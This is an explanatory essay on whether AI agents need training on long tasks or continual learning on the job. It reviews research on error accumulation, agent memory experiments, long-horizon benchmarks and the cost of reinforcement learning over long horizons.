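If Kokotajlo is right, the agent trained on tasks of up to an hour may at first succeed at the forty-hour project less often than the 67% that its success on the separate parts would suggest. Training on a few long projects should then close most of the gap, and training on more should add much less. The agent should also improve at other kinds of long projects. Extending its range again should take fewer new examples, particularly if long work requires a finite number of skills. If each doubling of task length instead took as many new long tasks as the last, long practice would soon account for nearly all of the cost of training.

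The view also implies that agents would do best on work that resembles their training or divides easily into parts, and would be worse at learning on the job. A discussion of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is short for software engineering) describes this pattern when considering how agents with fairly short horizons could still have a large impact. An agent that can build a web browser in a week but can't pick up a small company's unwritten procedures in the same time would fit the pattern.

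A company's spending on long tasks is a poor test of the view, because even in Kokotajlo's own numbers, half of the computation goes to them. A better test would be to give two models the same short training, then give one of them a tenth as many long tasks as the other. If the two did almost equally well on new long projects, most of the long practice would have been unnecessary. If the model with less practice did far worse, and more short tasks didn't help it catch up, models would need much more long practice than Kokotajlo thought.

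## The view that agents must keep learning while they work

Kokotajlo and the defenders of long practice disagree about what should go into training, but both expect training to produce a finished agent. On a third view, no number of training runs is enough, however long the runs are, because people learn much of what makes them good at a job by doing it. A programmer who joins a small company has to find out which customers still depend on an old feature, whose approval a change really needs, and which tests fail for no good reason. No textbook covers this, and much of it differs at the next company.

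### Patel's two arguments

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, notes that AI companies pay a supply chain of firms to build reinforcement learning environments that teach models skills such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. He argues that this preparation is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, since people don't have to rehearse every program they might use. If models won't soon learn that way, he argues, then AI that can automate nearly all knowledge work isn't close.

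Patel illustrates this with a conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had been checking slides to see whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and a model for it would be easy to train. But each lab prepares its slides differently, and the biologist does many other small tasks that change from day to day. Patel thinks human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training pipeline for each of these tasks.

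Patel considers two objections. The first is that teaching a skill once, during training, is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it at every company. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers but thinks people underestimate how much of most jobs is specific to the company. The second is that developers only need to train a superhuman AI researcher, which can then work out how to make models learn on the job. Patel doubts that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century. A developer with that plan would also have no reason to teach its models to make consulting slides.

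What companies spend on training is weaker evidence than Patel suggests, because customers will pay for good slides this year even if the developer expects its models to learn to make them on their own in three years. The dilemma also treats learning on the job as something models either have or lack, although Patel expects it to arrive gradually and take another five to ten years to reach human level. An agent that learned moderately well at work would still benefit from preparation, just as people spend years at school even though they learn quickly.

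Patel's second argument, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, is that AI companies waste their models' experience. Patel estimates that 30% to 50% of a company's computation goes to running models for users, which does almost nothing to improve them. Yet a model encounters what is really happening in an organisation, and the mistakes it tends to make there, only when it is in use. Patel compares the models to a brilliant graduate student who studies ever more classroom cases but never does an internship. The loss matters most for work that models can't practise in parallel copies, such as winning a court case.

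Companies do use some of this experience. DeepSeek, as described earlier, turns difficult jobs from its partners' sessions into training tasks. This helps a later model, but the agent that struggled with a job is no better prepared for the same job the next day.

### A world too big to rehearse

The best-known statement of this view is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by Silver and Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers. They argue that models have already used most of the human-written data that could improve them, and that agents' own experience will replace it. An agent would have one continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, whereas today's models mostly have short, separate conversations. Its rewards would come from the consequences of its actions.

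For example, a health agent could follow a user's sleep and activity over many months. Its reward could combine resting heart rate, hours of sleep and amount of exercise. Today a developer would more likely ask an expert whether the agent's advice looked good. Silver and Sutton object that an agent trained on such judgments can't discover a strategy that the expert underrates. One way to avoid long reward delays is to have an experienced engineer score an agent's design on the first day of a project, and the same objection applies to that method.

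Their main example of learning from experience is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system. It started with about 100,000 proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proof system. This is good evidence that a model can learn a lot from its own attempts, but a formal proof system can check definitively whether a proof is correct, and the model can start again any number of times. A health agent has one user, may wait months for a result, and can't go back to try different advice.

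Sutton and Khurram Javed, co-founders of the company Oak Lab, gave a more general reason for continual learning in a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Under what they call the big world hypothesis, the world is far more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains so many other agents. An agent therefore has to rely on rough approximations, and it does best with ones that suit the part of the world it is currently in. More simulated practice can't remove this problem, because a simulation is also much smaller than the world. Javed gave the example of people who lose their sense of how their body is positioned. They can't walk at first, but over two or three years they can relearn how by watching their feet.

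In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) list four ways the world can change after an agent's release. An agent that maintains a company's software would face all of them: its own edits change the code it will work on next month, suppliers update their libraries, managers change their priorities, and eventually something happens that never came up in training. Behdin et al. accept that a fixed agent is good enough when the problem is small enough to master, as with a checkers program that plays perfectly.

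They also describe systems that already learn in use. Cursor's Tab feature, which suggests a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor collects data on which suggestions people accept and releases an updated model about every two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them 28% more often. But each suggestion gets its own reward, usually within seconds, so we can't infer from Tab's success whether an agent could learn the same way from a decision whose results take months to appear.

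The size of the world doesn't settle the matter either, because it implies only that a fixed agent will always be imperfect, and an imperfect agent may still be competent. How much an agent would gain from learning at work has to be measured, and the gain probably differs a lot between fixing a standard bug and running a small company.

### Degrees of continual learning

Continual learning comes in degrees, according to *Defining Continual Learning*, part of a series on the forum LessWrong. An effective continual learner updates constantly, learns useful things from little experience and keeps its existing abilities.

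The simplest way for an agent to keep learning is to update text that it can read later. Programmers who use Anthropic's Claude Code can keep a file of instructions called CLAUDE.md, and skill files that explain how to do particular jobs. An agent that discovers a project's unusual test setting can write it in such a file and start the next session with that knowledge. An agent can also keep a larger store of past experience and search it when needed.

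Other updates change the software around the model. An agent that often fails to check its work could add an automatic check to its harness. An agent could also write a program for a repetitive job and keep it as a tool, though a faulty tool could harm its work from then on.

The most thorough kind of update changes the model's weights. Cursor has done this with Composer, its coding agent, as often as every five hours. Weight updates could turn a lesson into something like a habit, which the agent would apply without looking it up. They are also the riskiest kind of update, because learning something new can overwrite what the model knew before, a problem that researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Most users' sessions also lack a reliable score, so it is unclear what a model should learn from them.

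Cursor limits forgetting by combining data from very many users in each update. Javed pointed out that this doesn't help someone who wants to teach a personal copy of the model something specific. Sutton thinks forgetting is "totally curable". The cure would give each weight its own learning speed, so that most weights barely move when the model sees a new example, and would regularly add new units with random weights. But Javed doesn't expect this to work on existing models, so developers would have to train a new one with these methods from the start.

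### The reply from in-context learning

The main reply to this view is that an agent can learn a job without any change to its weights. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* presents this reply before rejecting it. People often say that new employees aren't worth their cost for the first six months. If an agent's input could hold everything from those six months, the agent could use all of it at the start of the seventh month. On this account, developers should keep making inputs longer and training models to use them well. In an interview with Patel in February 2026, Dario Amodei said that models are already very good at learning and adapting within an input of a million tokens. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, expects that scaling up current systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

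The reply first assumes that six months of work will fit in a model's input. At Cotra's rate of three tokens per subjective second, an eight-hour day is about 86,000 tokens, and 125 working days are about 11 million. The longest inputs at the start of 2026 were one to two million tokens. A record that kept only 30,000 tokens a day would need less than 4 million, which seems achievable. But agents' records are long. The bug-fixing agents Zhang describes used about 131,000 tokens a run, so 11 million tokens would hold only about 80 runs.

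Long inputs also take up a lot of computer memory. A model stores intermediate results for every token in its input to avoid recomputing them. This store grows in proportion to the input, and O'Neill and Partridge (2026) note in *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* that it soon needs more memory than the model's weights. A company can serve thousands of users with one copy of the weights, but it would need separate storage for each user's six months of input. Patel thinks this can't scale. Better model designs have already made much longer inputs practical, though, so memory may be a temporary obstacle.

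The second assumption is that a model can learn from a very long input, which is harder than finding a fact in it. Suppose three of those 80 bug fixes led to complaints weeks later, and all three changed the same undocumented part of the program. To learn from this, the agent has to connect events millions of tokens apart and then remember the connection at the right moment. The LessWrong post on continual learning describes models as quite bad at handling many interrelated facts in their input. In its thought experiment, someone wants useful scientific ideas from Talkie, a language model that lacks modern training data. Training Talkie on modern science would surely be easier than putting ten million tokens on the subject in its input.

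This thought experiment requires more learning than most jobs do. Talkie would have to learn whole sciences from its input, whereas a new employee already has an education and mainly needs to learn how one company works. An agent with good general training is in a similar position to that employee.

Models can also give old information too much weight. *Prosaic Continual Learning* reports that Kimi K2.5 treated notes at the start of its input as important even when they were irrelevant to the task, while Claude ignored an irrelevant note. The paper predicts that newer models will handle such notes better and that this ordinary kind of memory will become quite useful during 2026 and 2027.

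Finally, someone has to preserve what the agent has learned because, as *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out, it is otherwise lost when the conversation ends. If the harness saves the record and reloads it later, the agent is learning continually in the sense defined earlier, because its stored memory has changed. Supporters of the reply can therefore agree that agents must learn on the job, and deny only that this learning has to change the weights. Silver and Sutton say in a footnote that an agent may adapt either in context or by updating its weights. Sutton was stricter in the 2026 interview, where he dismissed the idea that today's assistants are continual learners, because "their weights never change".

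The reply may also imply that agents need training on long work after all. Amodei has suggested that models do worse on inputs longer than those they trained on. If so, an agent that relies on ten million tokens of experience may need training on inputs of that length.

### An experiment with persistent agents

In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents benefit from keeping a record of their earlier work. They gave five agents nine series of small machine learning problems, with three to five related problems in each. In one series, agents had to forecast traffic on several networks of road sensors. Agents had a time limit for each problem, normally 30 minutes, and could run experiments and submit as many solutions as they liked before choosing a final one. Hidden test data determined the scores.

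Each agent worked through every series under two conditions. The persistent version kept its conversation, files and code from one problem to the next. The reset version started each problem with a new session and an empty workspace. The model's weights were the same in both conditions and never changed.

The researchers converted all scores to a common scale with a maximum of 100. Besides the first and final solutions, they measured how quickly an agent found good ones:

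search score = (1/B) × ∫₀ᴮ best(t) dt

Here B is the time limit and best(t) is the score of the best solution the agent has submitted by time t, or zero if it has none. Suppose two agents each submit a single solution worth 80 points, one after 6 minutes and the other after 15. With a 30-minute limit, the first gets a search score of 64 and the second gets 40.

The table gives the persistent version's average advantage over the reset version, leaving out the first problem in each series.

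| Agent | Search score | First solution | Final solution | Minutes to first valid solution (persistent / reset) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +1.8 | +0.4 | 9.5 / 18.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.0 | +7.6 | 7.7 / 16.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | +1.3 | −0.9 | 7.7 / 11.1 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | +6.1 | −1.0 | −0.8 | 6.1 / 8.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +0.2 | 8.4 / 9.2 |

All five agents found good solutions sooner when they kept their earlier work, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended up with clearly better ones. That result depends heavily on two of the nine series. Across the other seven, Sonnet's final solutions improved by only about 1.2 points on average. The smaller gains in search score may also be partly due to chance. Qin and colleagues ran most comparisons once, and when they repeated some three times with GPT-5.6-Sol, the gain in search score varied by up to 7.1 points.

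Most of the advantage came from a faster start. A persistent agent could adapt code that already worked, while a reset agent had to write its own. When the researchers measured from each version's first valid solution, the advantage almost disappeared for every agent except Sonnet.

The advantage shrank as the deadline approached because the reset versions worked out for themselves much of what the persistent versions already had. The persistent versions' best solutions led by an average of 24 points a quarter of the way through the time limit, 15.7 points at the halfway mark and 1.2 at the deadline. The researchers also ran GPT-5.6-Sol on one series with limits of 15, 30 and 60 minutes per problem. With longer limits, persistence helped the search score and the final solution less but helped the first solution more, perhaps because the agent had learned more from longer work on the earlier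 problems.

In a further test, agents started every problem afresh but received short written lessons from earlier work. On a series of problems about energy data, lessons from the same series improved Sonnet's final solutions by 14.7 points compared with no lessons. Lessons from an unrelated series improved them by 14.9 points, so the gain didn't come from specific knowledge of the problems. GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern, gaining 5.0 points with lessons from the same series and 4.8 with lessons from an unrelated one.

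### How experience misled the agents

Some agents applied an old lesson too broadly. On one problem, Opus 5 began with a large set of experiments and reached the deadline without a valid solution. It then wrote itself a rule to produce a valid solution within about three minutes, before any tuning. The rule prevented another failure, but on a later problem the agent trained a simple model on part of the data and made only two valid submissions. The reset version made eight and scored 0.998 on a measure where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.978 for the persistent version. (Competition for computing resources also affected this series, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.)

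In other cases, an agent's experience helped it find a good solution early, but it then replaced that solution with a worse one. Kimi K3 had to find the formula behind some noisy data. It used methods from earlier problems to find a fairly simple formula within about seven minutes. It then kept adding terms until the formula fitted the visible data almost perfectly, and chose that version. On the hidden data, which included values outside the range it had seen, the simple formula worked moderately well and the final one did worse than always guessing the average.

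Memory is a less convincing explanation here. Reset agents also chose worse solutions than the best they had found, and for four of the five agents the average loss differed by less than a point between the two conditions. Kimi's experience gave it a head start, but Kimi didn't learn from it to distrust a fit that was too good.

These results bear only on the claim that agents must keep learning after release. Both versions of each agent had the same training, so the results can't show whether training must include long runs, or whether the agent must do those runs itself. The comparisons also covered only learning through stored records. Agents might gain more if they updated their weights, or if their developers had trained them on sequences of tasks without resets.

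The experiment gives this view little support for the kind of learning it tested. With half an hour per problem, most agents did about as well without memory of their earlier work as with it. But the problems favoured agents without memory, because they could learn nearly everything they needed by experimenting on the data they were given. A new programmer can't discover through half an hour of experiments that an important customer still relies on a feature everyone else has forgotten. If that fact came up only in a conversation three months ago, an agent without a record of the conversation won't learn it in time.

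## Whether long tasks need skills that short tasks do not

An agent that does one-hour jobs well may fail at a forty-hour project just because the project offers more chances to make mistakes. It may also fail because the project requires skills that an hour's work never does, such as abandoning a design that looked fine a few days earlier. If mistakes are the only problem, developers can solve it by making agents more reliable at short jobs. Agents that lack the necessary skills have to learn them, and people who favour long practice think only long runs can teach them.

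### How small errors add up

In the earlier example of a project with 100 stages, a single mistake ruined everything. An agent that gets each of *n* such steps right with probability *p* succeeds with probability p^n, and its odds are even at

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

This gives about 69 steps when *p* is 99% and 693 steps when it is 99.9%. Once *p* is high, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task the agent can manage.

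Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that short tests can hide progress. A rise in accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% looks trivial on a test of single steps, but it lets an agent complete tasks ten times as long. If developers halved the error rate per step at regular intervals, time horizons would grow exponentially, as METR has found they do, without agents needing any new skill.

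The formula assumes that the error rate stays the same throughout a task and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Repair would make a large difference. An agent that gets 99% of steps right but fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes, without taking extra steps, would also last about 693 steps. It would succeed as often as an agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes and fixes none, so we can't tell from success rates alone whether an agent is careful or good at recovering.

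### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied the same idea to METR's data, using minutes of human time instead of steps. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute, its success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and its time horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task would then square the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task.

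Under the model, the task length for 80% success should be 0.32 times the length for 50% success. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data at the time, METR's figures were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise. Across agents, the half-life curve fitted about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two. Ord thought the fit hinted that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them means failing the whole task, and that agents were bad at recovering from mistakes.

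People did better on long tasks than the model predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so they should have succeeded about 0.4% of the time on twelve-hour tasks, which are eight half-lives long. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, but that is the figure for six-hour tasks.) They succeeded more than 20% of the time. People may be better at repairing mistakes, but the human data also mixes people of different ability, which makes success fall more slowly as tasks get longer. On the other hand, AI Futures Project points out that people in METR's experiments tended to give up on long tasks, so the data probably understates what they could do.

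In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate for agents too. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve,

probability of success = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

where *t* is the task length and *h* the time horizon. When *k* is 1, this is the half-life model. When *k* is below 1, the risk of failure seems to fall as a task goes on. The estimates were about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. On tasks four times as long as the time horizon, the half-life model predicts 6% success, while these values give about 20% for agents and 31% for people. Ord also noted that *k* had changed little over the years. Newer agents had a lower risk of failure at every length, and had not become better at long tasks in particular.

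A falling curve of this kind can appear even if agents don't become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Suppose an agent gets through each hour 90% of the time on half of a benchmark's tasks, and only 30% of the time on the other half. It will succeed at 60% of one-hour tasks, 45% of two-hour tasks and 38% of three-hour tasks. Its failure rate appears to fall from 40% in the first hour to 25% in the second and about 16% in the third. The risk is actually constant within each task, and the overall rate falls because the long tasks the agent completes are mostly easy ones.

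Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that fitting the curve more carefully can't solve this problem. When β, the slope of METR's curve, is below 1, the same curve could come from tasks whose risk of failure per minute falls, stays constant or rises as the agent works. Repeated attempts at the same task can help distinguish these cases. If the risk is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is exactly as likely as succeeding once at a comparable two-hour task. If the risk rises, succeeding at the two-hour task is less likely. In METR's newer data, for the median of 20 models, succeeding twice at a one-hour task was about as likely as succeeding once at a 95-minute task, which suggests that the risk rises.

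The strength of this evidence depends on the data. Zhao found no model whose risk clearly fell. In METR's older release, the risk appeared to rise for all five leading models, even when Zhao compared only attempts from separate batches, which are less likely to share a fault such as a server problem. In the newer release, it rose clearly for three of the five leading models that allowed this comparison. But when Zhao used only tasks that people had actually timed, it didn't rise clearly for any of the ten leading models. The method also assumes that longer tasks are no harder per minute. If they are harder, success would fall in the same way without the agent getting worse as it works. Separating these explanations would require cutting the same task off at several lengths and running it repeatedly at each length.

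The best evidence from time horizons is slightly against the simplest version of error accumulation. We can't tell from it whether the additional risk comes from earlier mistakes, missing skills or harder tasks.

### A long task with nothing to plan

Sinha and colleagues tried to design a long task that required no planning and no knowledge beyond what the model was given. They gave models a dictionary that assigned whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. On each turn, a model received a word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total.

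All but the smallest of seven models were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of having made no mistakes. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, that chance would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50%. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones that had started equally well, so single-step tests would have missed this difference.

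The models' accuracy on each turn fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of a model's earlier answers, making all of them correct or a chosen share of them wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct record, accuracy was still lower than at the start, which suggests that the length of the record itself reduced accuracy. This decline was largely absent in models with more than 200 billion parameters. But even larger models did worse when the record contained more wrong answers, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. A model trained to continue text in the most likely way may continue a record full of mistakes by making more of them.

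Reasoning before answering removed the effect. Versions of Qwen3 that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking models to check their previous answers was much less effective. The checks took up space in the input and sometimes introduced new arithmetic errors.

Reasoning also helped when a model had to add many numbers in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers, while DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, could add over 100. Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. The comparison is meant to show how much reasoning helped. These models are from 2025, so the figures don't show what agents can do now.

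This result counts against the formula, because the error rate wasn't constant, but it gives little support to the claim that agents need long practice. A one-step test can't reveal self-conditioning, since the model has no earlier mistakes to copy. Yet training models to reason seems to have removed this weakness, and there is no sign that the training included long series of sums. So a skill that matters only in long tasks can still come from training on something else.

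Reasoning may not protect agents from their earlier errors in real projects, though. The reasoning models didn't refer back to earlier answers when working on a new turn, which may be why wrong answers did them no harm. Deleting older turns from the record also helped models that didn't reason. But an agent building on a database it designed three days ago can't ignore its earlier work. Sinha and colleagues also reviewed failed runs from three more realistic benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, but they acknowledge that it is hard to tell which steps in such runs were correct.

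The difficulty of each step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) used the same family of models and found that an explicit, written counter stayed correct where the running total had failed. The counter needed only an addition of one at each turn, while the total needed a lookup and a two-digit sum. One would expect this if reliability on each step determined how long a model could keep going.

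### Losing track of the work

Real projects require an agent to remember which decisions still apply. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 agent runs on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They lengthened tasks by adding required steps, such as checking permissions before changing a file, or by combining several tasks into one.

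Success fell slowly at first and then collapsed. If every step had carried the same risk of failure, success would have fallen fastest at the beginning, so this pattern suggests that something else went wrong on the longer tasks. But the collapse might also reflect a rapid increase in the number of steps. Each increase in length could add more than one step, and combined tasks created extra work, such as checking that stacking the second set of blocks hadn't knocked over the first. A clearer test would compare success on a combined task with success on its parts, as in the earlier example of the forty-hour project.

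Wang and colleagues sorted the failures into seven types and consider three of them largely specific to long tasks: forgetting an instruction that is still in the input, building on an earlier mistake, and losing information that no longer fits in memory. In an example of the first, a shopping agent filters for new products but puts a refurbished one in the cart many pages later. The researchers conclude that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks get longer, but their main chart doesn't show this change because it breaks failures down by subject area, not length. They also count planning errors among the failures that occur in short tasks, so practice on short tasks could in principle reduce them.

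In *LongDS-Bench*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how agents keep track of their work. They turned public data-analysis notebooks into 68 tasks, each a series of about 33 requests to the same agent. In one task about the film market, the 18th request temporarily changes the definition of a long film, and the agent must return to the old definition afterwards. The 24th request is for the scores as they stood at the 12th, before the agent applied a penalty. On average, a request depended on work from 11 requests earlier.

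The best of five models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 48% of the requests correctly. Across models, accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points from the first tenth of a task to the last. Between 52% and 69% of the wrong answers, depending on the model, came from problems that Xu and colleagues consider specific to long work. The most common problem was a cascade, in which the agent handles the current request correctly but uses a wrong result from an earlier one. Using the wrong version of the analysis was also common, while forgetting something was less common.

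Cascades can happen without a missing skill because, as the formula describes, one mistake spoils everything that depends on it. However, a skilled analyst might have noticed the bad result before using it. Choosing the wrong version is better evidence that long tasks need a distinct skill, because a single request has no earlier versions to confuse. The 47-point fall reflects both these problems and differences in difficulty, since agents did worse on requests to revise or restore earlier work than on requests to start something new.

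Agents also took 4.3 fewer steps per request late in a task than early on. Xu and colleagues think the agents were relying on what they had already built and checking it less. That is plausible, but later requests may also need fewer steps because the agent has already loaded the data and written much of the code. The researchers counted all steps together and did not count checks separately.

In another test, Xu and colleagues wiped the agent's working environment once partway through a task, leaving only the written record. Agents that had been doing badly improved slightly, and agents that had been doing well got much worse. They infer that a fresh start clears away accumulated errors but also destroys useful work. Some of this pattern would appear by chance, however, because they grouped the tasks by how well agents did without the reset. An agent that was unlucky the first time will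 tend to do better on a second attempt, whatever happens to its environment.

A better harness, the software around a model, might take over some of this bookkeeping. Chen and colleagues report that the same model often completes longer tasks in a better harness. On a sample of the LongDS tasks, though, OpenAI's coding agent Codex scored only about four points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro did in a simple harness.

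### Noticing a wrong turn

Cascades would matter much less if agents could find and repair their mistakes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examines 6,967 mistakes in agents' runs. After a first mistake, the agent recovered in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% it never noticed the mistake. After a wrong step, the next step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong. Some of that increase may come from hard tasks, on which an agent would make many mistakes even if none of them caused another. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by inserting the mistakes themselves.

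Whether agents recovered from mistakes depended on what they were working with. Software agents often failed to see their own mistakes but recovered anyway, because a failed test or an error message exposed the problem. Agents that operated a computer through its screen more often noticed a mistake but couldn't recover from it. *ASIWorld* (2026), in which agents have to survive in a simulated world, shows a similar dependence on feedback. Most agents eventually got past explicit errors, sometimes by trying commands until one worked. They did worse when nothing prompted them to act. Ten agents completed all three steps of growing food, but none cooked more than one basic type of meal.

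Agents may get better at recovering from errors during a run. *When to Intervene?* (2026) looks at pairs of errors in the same run. Agents recovered by themselves from 76% of later errors when the earlier one was of the same type, and from 47.5% when it was of a different type. This could be in-context learning, but some types of error may also be easier to fix every time they occur.

These findings make a reasonable case that noticing a quiet mistake is a separate skill from avoiding mistakes. They don't show that agents need long runs to learn it. A developer could give an agent a two-week-old project that contains a hidden design fault, and score whether the agent finds it within an hour. The agent would practise on the results of long work without having to do that work itself.

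Another METR observation from 2025 seems to point to missing skills. As AI Futures Project describes it, people usually did better on a hard task when they had more time, but agents working on tasks beyond their time horizon did not. If random slips were the only problem, an agent with time to spare could check its work and try again. The plateau suggests that the agent either couldn't identify what was wrong or had no other approach to try. But it might equally have lacked some ordinary programming knowledge that it could have learned from a short task. The observation is also becoming dated. AISI found that newer models benefit disproportionately from more computation per task, which suggests that the gap between agents and people has narrowed.

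### How many such skills could there be?

Even if long work needs skills of its own, there may not be many of them. This is the reasoning behind AI Futures Project's expectation, described earlier, that each increase in the length of task an agent can do will eventually be easier than the last. An agent that can do week-long tasks but not two-month ones presumably lacks some skill that matters over two months but hardly matters over a week. People have only a limited number of skills that agents lack. If we sorted these by the task length at which they begin to matter, many would fall under an hour, fewer at a day or a week, and hardly any at several years.

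AI Futures Project gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who built Facebook over twenty years by working on one stage at a time. He programmed a website, then raised money, then hired people. Each stage took far less than twenty years. What the whole project added was a need to learn new skills, combine them and recognise which one the moment called for, and someone who can do that for twenty years can probably do it for forty. (Some forecasts of faster-than-exponential growth in time horizons build on this argument.)

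The argument works best if a skill is something an agent either has or lacks, but keeping track of a project looks more like a matter of degree. An agent might get better at it every year without becoming perfect, just as its arithmetic might go from 99% to 99.9% correct. By the formula above, if an agent leaves even one mistake unrepaired per 10,000 steps, its chance of success falls to 50% after about 6,900 steps, however complete its list of skills. For an unlimited range, it would have to repair almost every serious mistake.

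Agents may also learn the remaining skills at an uneven pace. If a skill matters only in three-year projects, there are few examples to learn it from, and each new one takes a long time to produce. The last few skills could then take longer to learn than all the others.

Measuring very long tasks by how long people take to complete them also leaves out the people who never do. Andrew Wiles needed about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but many excellent mathematicians had tried and failed. An agent that failed at half of such tasks wouldn't necessarily lack any skill that people reliably have.

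If long tasks need only a few skills that short tasks seldom reward, a modest number of long tasks might be enough to teach them. That would help Kokotajlo's case, but the agent would still need those long tasks. Starting an agent in the middle of a long project would let it practice some of these skills, such as finding an old mistake or restoring an earlier version. It would work less well for choosing a design that will still be sound two months later, because the developer can't score that choice properly until someone has tried to build on it.

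## What it costs to learn from long tasks

To learn whether its designs still hold up after two months of work, an agent has to work through the full two months, probably many times. In Cotra's formula, the compute needed for such training is proportional to effective horizon length. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) tested this idea in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* by changing the horizon while keeping the task the same.

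### A fixed cost and a growing one

The agent saw a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of images, and had to name it. It immediately scored 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, and the next digit was random. A sensible algorithm would judge each answer by its own score. Hilton and colleagues instead made the algorithm credit each answer with the scores of later answers too, and shrank their weight at every step by a factor

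γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1)

where *h* is the horizon. When *h* is 1, γ is zero and only the answer's own score counts. When *h* is 256, γ is about 0.992, so the scores of hundreds of later digits affect the credit for each answer.

Those later scores are pure noise, since naming one digit has no effect on the next. Reinforcement learning estimates which change to the model's weights would raise the score fastest, and the noise makes this estimate, the gradient, less reliable. Its variance is approximately

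variance = Σ + Π × (h + 1/h − 2)

Σ is inherent in the task and remains even when every answer gets exactly the credit it deserves. The second part comes from poor credit assignment. It is zero when *h* is 1 and soon grows almost in proportion to *h*. If the variance doubles, averaging over twice as many samples makes the estimate as good as before. The number of samples that a model needs to reach a given level of skill should therefore be about

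samples = a + b × h

Suppose *a* is 1,000 and *b* is 1.

| Horizon *h* | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,001 |
| 10 | 1,010 |
| 100 | 1,100 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 11,000 |
| 100,000 | 101,000 |

Increasing the horizon from 1 to 100 raises the total by only 10%. The part that grows with the horizon equals the fixed part when *h* reaches *a/b*, which is 1,000 here. Well beyond that point, a horizon ten times longer makes the total nearly ten times larger.

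To test the prediction, Hilton and colleagues trained models of many sizes with horizons from 1 to 256 and counted the digits each needed to reach a 1% failure rate. Plotted against the horizon *h*, the counts lay close to a straight line. The fit was worse for larger models and short horizons. At the shortest horizons the count fell as *h* rose, which the researchers put down to badly tuned settings.

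They say the result "validates and refines" Cotra's analysis. Her formula has only the growing part, so it will be right once the fixed part is negligible, but they don't know whether the fixed part is negligible for any realistic task. It may not be for much software work. An agent has to learn to read code and write functions whether its project lasts an hour or a month, and if that accounts for most of what it has to learn, *a* will be large.

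The experiment is very different from such projects, though. In a real project, later results depend on earlier choices, so the algorithm can't ignore those results. The digit task also required no exploration, because the agent got useful feedback on every answer from the start. An agent that never finishes a two-week project has no such feedback to average.

Hilton and colleagues also trained agents on a one-against-one version of the game Dota 2. A model of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on the digits with a horizon of 1. They suggest a longer horizon, in some broader sense, is part of the reason. They also suspect the horizon grows during training, as an agent masters the skills that give quick feedback and moves on to skills with slower feedback. If they are right, a developer could improve an agent efficiently for a long time before the length of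 the tasks began to matter.

### What theorists have proved

Theorists ask how many complete runs an algorithm needs before it is almost certain to find a nearly optimal strategy, and how that number grows with the number of steps in a run, H. In 2018, Jiang and Agarwal conjectured that it must grow at least in proportion to H, as it did in every guarantee then known. *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) disproved this with a guarantee that grows only as roughly the cube of the logarithm of H. Going from 100 steps to 10,000 multiplies the number of runs in that guarantee by at most about eight.

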